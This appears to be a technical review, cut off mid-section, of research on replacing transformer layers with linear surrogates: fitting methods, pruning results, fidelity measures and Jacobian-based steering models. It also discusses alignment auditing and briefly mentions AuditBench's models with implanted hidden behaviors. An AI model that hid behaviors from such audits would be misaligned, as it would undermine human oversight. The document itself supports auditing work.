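# Which transformer layers can be replaced by simple linear maps, and what that tells an auditor

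## What it means to replace a transformer layer with a linear map

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns each token of text (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and a final step converts them into probabilities for the next token. The layers are nonlinear, and people usually assume they have to be, because a stack of purely linear layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

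Researchers can sometimes replace a layer of a trained model with a single linear map (a fixed matrix multiplication plus a constant) and barely change the model's predictions. With other layers, the same swap makes the predictions much worse. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one component at a time in several small models and measured perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts real text. The swap raised perplexity by 0.38% at the least affected layer of GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, and by 513% at the first layer of Pythia-2.8B, an open model built for research. For AI safety, the question is whether that difference can help an auditor decide where in a model to look.

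### The transformer block

The running vector for each token is the *residual stream*. It has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and thousands in large models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back.

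Those components come in pairs. An attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron), together with the additions that connect them to the stream, make up one *block*. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, write a block with input X and output L as two steps:

Y = X + Attention(Norm(X))

L = Y + MLP(Norm(Y))

Some models, such as Pythia, run the two sublayers in parallel on the same input, but the parts are the same. The additions are linear, so all the nonlinearity is in Attention, MLP and Norm.

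Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention sublayer has several heads, and each head multiplies every token's vector by a matrix, takes a weighted average of the results over the current and earlier tokens, and multiplies that average by another matrix. To get the weights, the head compares pairs of tokens and passes the scores through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Elhage and colleagues isolate the nonlinear part with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record all the attention weights, then runs again with those weights frozen. A head with frozen weights is a linear function of its input, so attention is nonlinear because the weights normally depend on the text.

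The MLP works on one token at a time and applies the same function at every position:

MLP(x) = W_out · act(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

In GPT-2, the matrix W_in expands the vector to four times its width, the activation function "act" applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and W_out returns the vector to its original width. Balogh notes that without the activation function, the two matrices multiply into one and the MLP becomes a single linear map plus a constant. Llama-style models use a gated MLP, which adds another source of nonlinearity by multiplying two projections of the input together.

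Normalization controls the size of the vectors before each sublayer. The standard form subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Only the division is nonlinear, so the other steps can be folded into neighboring matrices. Even the division may matter little. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced it with division by a fixed number throughout every GPT-2 model, which raised the largest model's prediction loss by about 0.03. But they had to remove the normalization steps one at a time and fine-tune the model in between, because removing them all at once broke it irreparably.

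### Fitting a linear surrogate

A *linear surrogate* is a linear map plus a constant, fitted to stand in for a layer or part of one:

Ŷ = W X + b

Here X is the vector that enters the layer, Y is the vector that leaves it, and Ŷ is the surrogate's estimate of Y. To find W and b, a researcher runs the intact model on some text, called the *calibration data*, and records X and Y for every token. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) used only 256 samples of web text, and Balogh used only 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia.

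The best W and b are those that minimize the average squared distance between Y and Ŷ, and they have an exact formula. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = E[Y] − W E[X]

where E means the average over the calibration data. The constant therefore makes the surrogate map the average input to the average output. Substituting it back and setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives W C_XX = C_YX, and so

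W = C_YX C_XX⁻¹

C_XX is the covariance matrix of the inputs (how their dimensions vary together), and C_YX is the cross-covariance of outputs with inputs. The fit is ordinary linear regression with many outputs. The remaining error on the calibration data is uncorrelated with the input, so no further linear correction can reduce it. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) fits GPT-2's MLPs this way and treats the remaining error as the purely nonlinear part of the layer.

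The inverse in that formula is hard to compute stably because a few dimensions of a transformer's activations vary far more than the others, so Balogh adds a small penalty on large weights. The same imbalance can make surrogates trained by gradient descent, the usual way of fitting neural networks, fit very poorly. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) trained a linear layer for 3,000 steps to imitate an early GPT-2 MLP, and it explained only about 25% of the output's variance, while the exact formula explained 95%. A study that stopped at 3,000 steps would have wrongly reported that the MLP was strongly nonlinear.

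The surrogate generally differs from the original layer with its activation function removed, because the fit depends on the data as well as on the layer. For example, the function max(0, x) is flat below zero and a straight line above it. If the inputs follow a standard bell curve around zero, the best linear fit is roughly 0.5x + 0.4, and it explains about 73% of the variance. If the same curve is centered on 3 instead, nearly all the inputs land on the straight part, and a line fits the same function almost perfectly. A claim that a layer is "linear" therefore applies only to the kind of text it was tested on.

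### R², order and perplexity cost

The standard score for a fit is R², the share of the layer's output variance that the surrogate explains:

R² = 1 − E‖Y − Ŷ‖² / Tr(C_YY)

The denominator of R² is the variance of the output, summed over all its dimensions. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always outputs the average output scores 0. Researchers normally compute R² on held-out text. Erdogan and colleagues report the normalized error, 1 − R².

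Because R² adds up variance across output dimensions, a few high-variance dimensions can dominate it. The most linear MLP Whipp found in GPT-2 has an R² of 0.996, but the median R² of its output dimensions, scored separately, is only 0.16. Almost all the variance lies along one direction, and the output along that direction is close to a linear function of the input.

The *order* of a surrogate is the number of dimensions it uses. This is the rank of its matrix or, for surrogates that track a state from layer to layer, the size of that state. Whipp measures it as the smallest rank that achieves 90% of the full surrogate's R². The order is 1 for the GPT-2 MLP just mentioned, and 376 out of a possible 768 for the first MLP of Pythia-160m, which has an R² of 0.92. Both layers count as highly linear, but only the GPT-2 layer has a simple surrogate.

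R² concerns one layer's output, while the *perplexity increase* concerns the whole model. It is how much the model's perplexity on real text rises when the surrogate replaces the layer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to the actual next tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Balogh reports the increase in percent and Whipp in points, so the figures must be converted before they can be compared. An increase of 0.77 points for one GPT-2 MLP, against Whipp's baseline of 64.25, is about 1.2%.

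### Which part to replace

An MLP is the most natural candidate for replacement by a linear map, since both work on one token at a time. Whipp and Balogh both study MLPs.

Erdogan and colleagues replace attention with a linear map fitted token by token, so its output at each position depends only on that position's own vector. Unlike the original sublayer, the replacement moves no information between tokens. It can reproduce only what the token's own vector already predicts, such as the output of a head that mostly attends to the token itself. Any exchange between tokens has to happen in the remaining attention sublayers. This appeals to engineers because a replaced sublayer no longer has to store anything about earlier tokens. Replacing 8 of 32 attention sublayers cuts the memory used for earlier tokens by a quarter.

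A surrogate can also replace a whole block or several consecutive blocks. To replace several, Shopkhoev and colleagues fit one matrix that takes the model from one block's MLP to the state several blocks later, then merge it into that MLP's existing weights. These larger replacements lower benchmark scores more. Mistral-7B has 32 blocks and averages 70.2 over eight benchmarks. When Erdogan and colleagues replaced eight attention sublayers, the average fell to 70.0, but replacing eight whole blocks lowered it to 59.4. R² also means something different at this scale, because a block's output contains its input. Where the block adds little, a surrogate that only copied the input would already have a high R².

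Replacement differs from *pruning*, which deletes a component and lets the residual stream carry its input past unchanged. For a single sublayer, deletion amounts to a surrogate with W and b both zero. The least-squares fit can therefore never do worse than deletion in squared error on the calibration data, though it may do no better where it counts. With 16 of Mistral's attention sublayers gone, Erdogan and colleagues' surrogates averaged 58.8 and an earlier deletion method, DROP, averaged 52.9. But with only eight gone from Llama-3.1-8B, both averaged 69.8. (The two methods choose their layers by different criteria, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

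When deleting a layer works as well as replacing it with a linear map, the successful replacement is poor evidence that the layer was computing something linear, because the layer may have been contributing very little on the benchmarks used.

Pruned models are often retrained, or "healed", to recover lost performance, and their scores after healing are a bad guide to how faithful a surrogate is. Whipp briefly trained one linear replacement on Wikipedia text and got a perplexity 6.92 points below the original GPT-2's. GPT-2 with its original MLP improved by 20.70 points after the same extra training. The gain came from training on the Wikipedia text, which GPT-2 had not seen before.

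### Three kinds of fidelity

The word "faithful" can mean different things in different studies of surrogates. *Activation fidelity* is how closely the surrogate reproduces the layer's own output, usually measured by R². *Behavioral fidelity* is how little the whole model's predictions change when the surrogate replaces the layer, measured by the increase in perplexity or by benchmark scores. *Sensitivity fidelity* is how well the surrogate predicts the effect of a small change to the activations.

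A surrogate's R² does not reliably predict how much perplexity will rise when it replaces a layer. Whipp's surrogate for the first MLP of llama-160m has an R² of 0.96, but inserting it adds 76 points to a baseline perplexity of about 41. In the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, surrogates for two MLPs explain 4 to 7% of the variance, yet they add only 2.9 to 5.1 points to a baseline of 19.8.

In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) tested sensitivity fidelity. They added a small vector at one layer of GPT-2-large, along a direction associated with a concept such as toxicity, and measured how far the model's final score for that concept moved. A surrogate of order 32, where the full model uses 1,280 dimensions, predicted which layers would respond most, with rank correlations of 0.99 or higher. This was a *local* surrogate, valid near one prompt's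 activations and with the other tokens' vectors held fixed. The surrogates of Whipp, Balogh and Erdogan and colleagues are *global*, meaning that each uses one fixed map for all inputs. Nettasinghe and Joseph use theirs to predict and plan interventions while the full model still does the computing, so they have no perplexity increase to compare with Whipp's. These kinds of results are not directly comparable, even when they concern the same model.

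### Why an auditor might care

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" more broadly, to mean outside experts verifying a developer's safety and security claims with access to non-public information. It also notes that audits have costs, some of which will never go away, so auditors have to allocate their effort efficiently.

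If a layer has a faithful linear surrogate, an auditor could study the surrogate, which is just a matrix and a constant, and spend the saved time on layers that have none. It would also help to predict which layers have surrogates without testing each one. Candidate predictors include canonical correlations (how strongly the best-matched directions in a layer's input and output move together) and Hankel singular values (numbers from control theory that rank a system's internal states by their influence).

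Auditors who look inside models already have to choose layers. In AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors, each tool that inspects activations works at a single layer, either layer 40 or 50 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most effective tool only generated varied prompts and collected the answers. With it, an automated investigator succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 35.5% with ordinary chat access. Choosing layers better would therefore improve the tools that inspect activations, which are not currently the most productive part of an audit.

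Some evidence suggests that checking a fraction of the layers can be enough. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tests a way to audit a model's weight changes for signs of harmful fine-tuning. The audit's rank correlations were 0.968 to 0.987 with an evenly spaced quarter of the layers, and 0.988 to 0.992 with all of them. A quarter of the layers was enough because the trace was spread across the whole model, so the result gives no reason to think that auditors should check the nonlinear layers in particular.

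Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole system from one component in isolation, and a layer's surrogate is a very small component. The errors measured for a linear surrogate also apply only to the text used to measure them. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, attaches machine-checkable certificates to surrogates for transformer blocks, so that a third party can recompute the errors. His surrogates are copies of the blocks rather than linear maps, but their certificates also cover only the prompts on which he measured the errors.

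## The view that many layers are close to linear and can be replaced

Some researchers argue that a trained transformer is mostly linear. On this view, the first layers and sometimes the last need their nonlinearity, while the layers in between make small adjustments to the residual stream that a matrix could make almost as well. The case rests on experiments in which researchers deleted a quarter of a model's blocks and its exam scores barely changed, or replaced eight consecutive blocks with a single matrix without retraining. In GPT-2 Large, Balogh replaced each MLP in turn with a linear surrogate, and the worst of the 36 replacements raised perplexity by only 3.7%.

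### Linear shortcuts and deleted blocks

The early evidence came from skipping layers. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a 48-layer GPT-2 and through BERT, an older model that fills in masked words. They picked one token at random in each sentence and recorded its vector after every layer. For every pair of layers, they fitted a matrix that maps the earlier vector to the later one. They compared these maps with the then-standard practice of reading the earlier vector as if it were the later one.

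The fitted matrices had the higher R² throughout both models. Jumping from an early layer of GPT-2 straight to the end gave the full model's top prediction 28–45% of the time, and one of its top ten 62–82% of the time. That is high agreement for one matrix applied to one token's vector, though the top prediction still differed more often than it matched. Yom Din and colleagues also replaced sublayers separately. Replacing attention did the least harm, even though only attention moves information between tokens.

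A year later, two groups did without the matrix and simply deleted blocks. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, ranked blocks by a score they call Block Influence:

BI = 1 − E[cos(X, L)]

X and L are again the block's input and output. A low score means the block hardly changes the vector's direction. Deleting the nine lowest-scoring of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, only from 45.4 to 44.0.

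The same pruning does much more damage on other measures. The model's score on XSum, a summarization test, fell from 19.40 to 0.67. In a lower-precision copy of Llama-2-7B, removing nine blocks raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 while the MMLU score stayed at 43. The larger Llama-2-13B kept most of its XSum score after ten of its 40 blocks were removed. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when a model writes many tokens in a row.

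Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted the run of consecutive layers whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, then fine-tuned the model briefly to repair the damage. Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half its layers before its MMLU score collapsed to the level of guessing. The threshold was about 35% for Mistral-7B and 20% for Qwen models. But loss on ordinary text rose steadily from the first deletion, as did the damage on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and HellaSwag (common-sense sentence completion), so a flat MMLU curve is poor evidence that the missing layers were doing nothing. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge.

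### Why successive layers look almost identical

The best-known number for this view comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They recorded token vectors before and after each block and computed

score = 1 − min_A ‖X̃A − L̃‖²

where X̃ and L̃ hold the centered input and output vectors of all the tokens, each set scaled to a total length of 1. This is the R² of the best linear map, scored on the same text that supplied the fit. Across GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models, they found a score of about 0.99.

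The residual connection inflates that number. Write the block's output as L = X + F, where F is the vector the block adds. A linear map can reproduce the X part perfectly by copying it, so all the error comes from F. The error is therefore the same whether one scores the map on L or on F, and only the variance in the denominator differs:

1 − R²(L) = (1 − R²(F)) · Tr(C_FF) / Tr(C_LL)

Suppose F is a tenth as long as X and uncorrelated with it. F then accounts for 1/101 of the output variance, and R²(L) is at least 0.99 even if no linear map can predict any of F. Cosine similarity has the same problem. If a block adds an orthogonal vector a tenth as long as its input, the cosine between input and output is 1/√1.01, or 0.995, whatever the block computed.

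Men and colleagues explain why blocks add so little relative to the stream. Normalization keeps a sublayer's output about the same size at every depth, while the stream grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. If every layer added an orthogonal vector of the same length, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the thirty-first layer would be √(30/31), or about 0.98. Their derivation is for a randomly initialized model, so the stream is similar from one layer to the next even before training.

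Razzhigaev and colleagues saw the problem themselves. They measured how small the blocks' contributions are, and they recomputed the score after subtracting each block's input from its output. It fell substantially. They show the fall as curves and do not put a number on it, but another of their experiments implies a ceiling for two models. Fine-tuning OPT-1.3B on yes/no questions raised its score without the residual by 0.38. Since the score cannot exceed 1, it must have started at 0.62 or lower. The same reasoning gives at most 0.64 for OPT-2.7B. (The other models' scores rose too little for the argument to say much about them.)

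Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty that pushed the vectors of successive layers toward a cosine similarity of 1. The linearity score fell at every layer, though one would expect it to rise, and the 650-million-parameter model's average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They speculate that the blocks became more nonlinear to compensate for the penalty. In any case, similarity between a block's input and output is a bad guide to whether the block's own computation is linear.

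### Replacing a run of blocks with one matrix

ReplaceMe (Shopkhoev and colleagues) provides better evidence, because it tests how the model behaves after the replacement. The user first chooses n, the number of consecutive blocks to remove. For each possible starting point i, the method measures the cosine distance between the stream after block i and the stream after block i + n, averaged over the calibration data. It then removes the n consecutive blocks with the smallest distance.

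The next step is to fit a matrix T. Let M be the output of the MLP in block i, the last block before the cut, and let Y be the stream just before that output joins it. The aim is

T M + Y ≈ L

where L is now the stream after the last removed block. The matrix only acts on M, while Y passes through unchanged. With a squared-error objective, T has the usual regression formula, with M as the input and L − Y as the target. The alternative objective is to minimize the cosine distance for each token. That has no exact formula, so Shopkhoev and colleagues start from the identity matrix and use gradient descent.

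Finally, they multiply T into W_out, the MLP's last matrix. The pruned model then has no extra parameters and runs exactly like a shorter transformer.

With a quarter of Llama 2 7B removed, the model kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score with the cosine objective and 89.9% with least squares. The best competing method in the comparison kept 92.0% but needed retraining. These percentages somewhat overstate how well every method preserved performance, because the average includes tests on which the intact model did no better than chance. On one Chinese test with three possible answers, the model scored 33.0% both before and after the removal. On a Chinese idiom test, where the intact model scored above chance, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 25.2% with the cosine objective and to 18.9% with least squares.

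Perplexity shows the benefit of the replacement matrix more clearly than multiple-choice accuracy does. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of fiction passages, Llama 3 8B Instruct has a perplexity of 3.1. Deleting a quarter of the model, with no healing, raised that to 2,217. Replacing the deleted part with a least-squares matrix lowered it to about 20, and a cosine-fitted matrix lowered it to about 16. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed much less, at 58% after deletion and 63% with either matrix, compared with 70% for the intact model.

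Much of that repair may come from rescaling the vectors. When Shopkhoev and colleagues restricted T to a diagonal matrix, which can only rescale each dimension, perplexity still fell to 89. With a matrix that could rotate or reflect the vectors but not rescale them, it was 701. So deletion seems to fail largely because the remaining layers receive vectors of the wrong scale, and correcting the scale falls far short of reproducing what the eight blocks compute.

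The results improve with model size. At 25% compression, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 kept 87.7% of its score, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 kept 91.8%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 kept 96.6%. This trend is some of the best evidence for the view, since the models that matter most for safety are large.

### Why the smallest squared error is not the best choice

Least squares gives the matrix with the smallest squared error on the calibration data, yet the cosine objective gave a better model. A plausible reason is that squared error depends heavily on the tokens and dimensions with the largest values, while the cosine objective weights every token equally and ignores vector length. Direction probably matters more than length because the next sublayer normalizes its input.

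Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, give a more general explanation. Let δ be the error that a replacement leaves in the residual stream. For small errors, the change in the model's predictions (measured by KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions) is approximately

D ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ

where G, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the predictions respond to a change in each direction. Ordinary squared error amounts to assuming that all directions matter equally. They do not, so a large error in one direction can be harmless while a much smaller one elsewhere ruins the output. When Su and colleagues ranked blocks by plain squared error, the rankings were inconsistent from model to model.

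A least-squares repair can make a pruned model worse. Su and colleagues found the best eight layers to delete from Qwen3-14B. Deleting them raised perplexity from 15.0 to 23.1, and adding the fitted matrices raised it further, to 25.6. The same happened in Gemma-3-4B. Predictions got worse even though each matrix reduced the squared error at its own location. This may be because the deletions were in several separate places and each matrix was fitted as though the rest of the model were intact.

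No single replacement is best for every purpose. Adding a penalty on large weights to the cosine objective raised Llama 3 8B's retained accuracy from 90.9% to 91.6%, but also raised perplexity from 15.9 to 22.1. The calibration data had a larger effect on accuracy. A least-squares matrix fitted on ordinary web text retained 80.5% of the model's accuracy, while one fitted on instructions and answers retained 89.6%.

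### Newer and larger models

Studies from 2026 repeated these experiments on newer open models and support a weaker version of the view. In the most thorough test, Su and colleagues grouped layers in pairs and tried removing every combination of up to six pairs in three models and up to four pairs in Qwen3-14B. They scored each of the about 53,000 pruned models with and without least-squares replacement. The table gives perplexity after removing eight layers.

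| Model | Layers | Intact | Best deletion | ReplaceMe's choice | Best linear replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 26.5 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13.7 | 33.6 | 40.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 21.3 | 19.1 |

Linear replacement clearly beats deletion in all four models if the right layers are picked. But the last column shows the lowest perplexity that any choice of layers could achieve with this kind of replacement, and it is still 20–62% above the intact model's. Fitting the matrix better might narrow the gap. Replacing eight layers at once is also a much harder test than replacing one.

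One finding in the same study supports the view. Deleting two nearby layers usually harms the model more than the two separate deletions combined, so the best layers to delete are scattered through the model. The best layers to replace with linear maps, however, form a single run of adjacent layers, or one run plus a short second one. One matrix can evidently reproduce part of what neighboring layers do jointly. The exceptions are a few critical pairs in every model, usually near the start, and deleting any one of them more than doubles perplexity.

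ReplaceMe's rule for choosing which blocks to cut, which picks the run with the lowest cosine distance, is less reliable. Shopkhoev and colleagues tried every run of eight blocks in Llama 3 8B and found that the run with the lowest distance gave the highest accuracy. Across a wider set of choices and models, Su and colleagues found that the rule led to perplexity 11–189% above the best possible. On Qwen3.8-27B, a newer design that mostly uses a form of attention that needs less compute, the rule picked the first layers, and a search that fits the matrix before scoring each candidate more than halved the perplexity.

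Other studies have found that similarity is a weak guide. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed one layer from Qwen3-8B. Removing layer 7, chosen by similarity of representations, raised perplexity by 9.6%. When the layer was chosen by swapping pairs of layers and measuring the effect on predictions, it was layer 17, and removing it raised perplexity by 2.5%. Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Block Influence*, adjusted Block Influence to account for how changes at a layer carry through to the final residual stream. This improved accuracy after pruning by up to 19 points on models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, Kim and colleagues found that the set of layers that look redundant in Llama and Qwen models changes substantially with the calibration objective, which would mean that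 redundancy is not a fixed property of a layer.

All of this concerns which blocks to remove. *SHIFT-LLM* (Bahri, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the blocks themselves are linear. For each removed block, it fits a linear surrogate that uses the block's own input to predict F, the vector the block would have added. Since F excludes the input carried forward by the residual connection, that connection can't account for a good fit.

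They removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averages 71.0 on seven benchmarks when intact. Removing the deepest blocks lowered the average to 43.3, and the surrogates raised it to 59.1. With the best of the six selection rules, deletion alone scored 61.2 and the surrogates added only one point. On Qwen2-1.5B they added one or two points under every rule, and on Vicuna-7B they made one pruned model 4.4 points worse. The surrogates help most where deletion lowers the score a lot, and their success is much evidence of linearity only in those cases.

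### Single MLPs, one token at a time

The most direct evidence that the layers' own computation is nearly linear comes from Balogh, who replaced MLPs one at a time. An MLP's output does not include its input, so the residual connection cannot inflate the fit. For each of the six models, the table shows which layers' replacements produced the smallest and largest rises in perplexity, and the size of each rise. Layer numbers start at 0.

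| Model | MLPs tested | Cheapest | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | +0.38% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | +8.6% (layer 5) | +117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | +3.1% (layer 12) | +28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | +7.4% (layer 6) | +31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513% (layer 0) |

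GPT-2 Large fits the view almost perfectly. Pythia-2.8B fits it well in the middle, where replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 degrades performance by less than 4%, but very poorly at the start. The smaller Pythia models don't fit it well anywhere, although Balogh tested only a few of their layers. Pythia may differ from GPT-2 because it runs attention and the MLP in parallel. In GPT-2, attention has already combined information from other tokens by the time the MLP runs, so the MLP may have less left to do.

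Balogh suggests why an MLP might be nearly linear. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, returns roughly its input when the input is above 1 and roughly zero when it is below −3. Small deviations then average out over thousands of hidden units. This explanation only works if each unit's inputs mostly stay on one side of the function's bend, as with max(0, x).

Replacing several layers at once can also raise perplexity by much more than the combined single-layer increases. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. If the errors were independent, these increases would compound to at most about 34%, but replacing all twelve layers at once raised perplexity by 246%.

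Balogh compared each token's prediction loss with the original MLP and with the surrogate. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the surrogate's median increase in loss was only 0.003, but for one token in twenty the increase was 0.45 or more. Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that a few tokens in OPT-1.3B had far larger linear errors than the rest. A small average increase in loss can therefore hide a minority of tokens for which the nonlinearity matters a great deal.

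Balogh then trained a gate, a simple classifier that uses the MLP's input to choose between the linear surrogate and the full MLP for each token. It has one weight per input dimension plus a constant. In GPT-2 models, it could send 25–56% of tokens through the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%. The gate is a poor classifier. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random token from one class above a random token from the other, was 0.54–0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. It works mainly because most tokens can safely go through either the surrogate or the full MLP.

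A token's identity did not reliably predict whether it needed the nonlinear MLP, although the gate at first seemed to separate function words such as "the" from content words. Balogh listed 221 tokens that on average needed the nonlinear MLP at layer 12, then looked for them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared often enough to test, only 47 still needed it, and 40 did better with the surrogate. The correlation between a token's need in the two sets of text was 0.04, and it was slightly negative on fiction. Thirteen token features, including frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variation.

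A gate given only what earlier layers had added to the token did about as well as the full gate. So the need for nonlinearity depends on context, though context predicts it only weakly. An auditor therefore could not list the words for which a layer is safe to treat as linear.

### Are some nonlinear MLPs harmful?

Balogh goes further and argues that some of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs "were actively harmful". Part of the evidence is that the gated version had a lower perplexity than the original at four of 23 layers. The largest improvement was 0.10%, measured on 12,000 tokens after choosing the best of four gate designs at each layer, so it could easily be noise.

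Balogh got the larger effect by fine-tuning. He first replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 with fixed linear maps, which raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 22.98 to 27.09. He then trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia for 2,000 steps, and perplexity fell to 20.64, 10.2% lower than the original. Taken alone, this result seems to show that the model works better without those four nonlinearities.

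But fine-tuning the original model as a control, with its MLPs intact, improved perplexity by 14.8%, while continued training of the linearized model improved it by 13.5%. If the MLPs had been harmful, the linearized model should have improved more than the control.

Only a gated version beat the control. It blended each surrogate with its original MLP and reached 19.00, an improvement of 17.3%. That model still has all four MLPs, and its gates give them about 36% of the weight on average. The result shows that GPT-2 Medium can benefit from having both paths and a learned way to mix them, but not that the MLPs were harmful. The gain might come from the extra path and the gates' 262,000 trainable parameters, because Balogh did not give the control an equally large addition. Balogh also tested only one model.

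The linearized model also did worse on fiction. After fine-tuning, its perplexity on LAMBADA was 38.6% above the original's. Most of that increase was there before fine-tuning, although Balogh attributes it to the fine-tuning on Wikipedia. Replacing the four layers with surrogates fitted on Wikipedia text immediately raised perplexity by 17.9% on Wikipedia and by about twice as much, 36.7%, on LAMBADA, which the surrogates had not been fitted to.

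## The view that low-order linear models hold around a given prompt

A layer can be strongly nonlinear across all text and still respond almost linearly to small changes around one prompt, just as a curve looks straight under enough magnification. Researchers who take this local view want a small linear model of how slight changes to the activations on a given prompt affect the output, for example when steering the model away from toxic language. They do not need a surrogate for the layer that works across all text. The best evidence comes from Nettasinghe and Joseph, whose order-32 surrogates predicted almost perfectly which layers of GPT-2-large respond most to such changes. But a local surrogate can be that accurate even if no layer can be replaced by a linear map.

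### What a Jacobian describes

Local surrogates are built from *Jacobians*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives for a function f that turns one vector into another. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output number changes when the j-th input number changes and the others stay fixed. Multiplying the Jacobian J by a small push δ estimates how the output will move:

f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + J δ

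The Jacobian J depends on the starting point h, so it generally changes with the prompt. The terms that the linear approximation leaves out grow with the square of the change to h, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes for steering, so doubling a small change roughly quadruples the error. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) adds that the usable range is shorter where the function curves more sharply.

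The function max(0, x) shows how a local linear model differs from a least-squares surrogate. Its Jacobian is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = −2, and each value gives the exact effect of any change in x that does not cross zero. The least-squares line from the earlier bell-curve example has a slope of 0.5, which is wrong at both points.

Yet 0.5 is also the average of the local slopes. By Stein's lemma, when the inputs are Gaussian, in any number of dimensions, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares matrix W exactly. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the two can differ. A layer can therefore have an excellent local surrogate at every prompt but a poor global one, when the Jacobians vary so much between prompts that their average is a poor approximation to any of them.

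### Treating depth as time

Nettasinghe and Joseph take their method from control engineering, where engineers describe a machine by its *state*, the numbers that determine what it does next. They treat each block as one step in time. The state is the residual-stream vector of the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the next token. They hold the other tokens' vectors fixed, so each block becomes a function of a single vector. This loses no accuracy in a GPT-style model, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change at the last token cannot affect the others.

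They first find a concept direction v at every layer. For toxicity, they run toxic and harmless prompts through the model, subtract one group's average last-token vector from the other's, and scale the difference to length 1. Steering then means adding a multiple of v to the last token's vector.

Next they take the Jacobian A_k of each block k at the vectors that a prompt produces. Adding a change of size u in direction v_k before block k changes the vector after that block by about A_k v_k u. Each later block multiplies the change by its own Jacobian.

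In GPT-2-large, each of these Jacobians has 1,280 × 1,280 entries, or about 1.6 million. To shrink them, Nettasinghe and Joseph keep only 32 directions at each layer, which they store as the columns of a matrix P. The first is the concept direction. The other 31 come from a *Krylov construction*, which applies the blocks' Jacobians (averaged over 128 prompts) to a push, one after another, and collects the directions into which the push spreads. Using these directions predicted the model's response better than using random ones, especially on the hardest tasks.

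The reduced model for block k has a 32 × 32 matrix and a vector for the push:

Ā_k = P_{k+1}ᵀ A_k P_k

b_k = P_{k+1}ᵀ A_k v_k

Multiplying these through the remaining blocks gives the predicted *gain* g_k, which is how far the final concept score moves per unit of push before block k:

g_k = C Ā_{L−1} ⋯ Ā_{k+1} b_k

L is the number of blocks. C extracts the concept score from the final state by selecting the first coordinate, since the concept direction is the first of the 32 directions.

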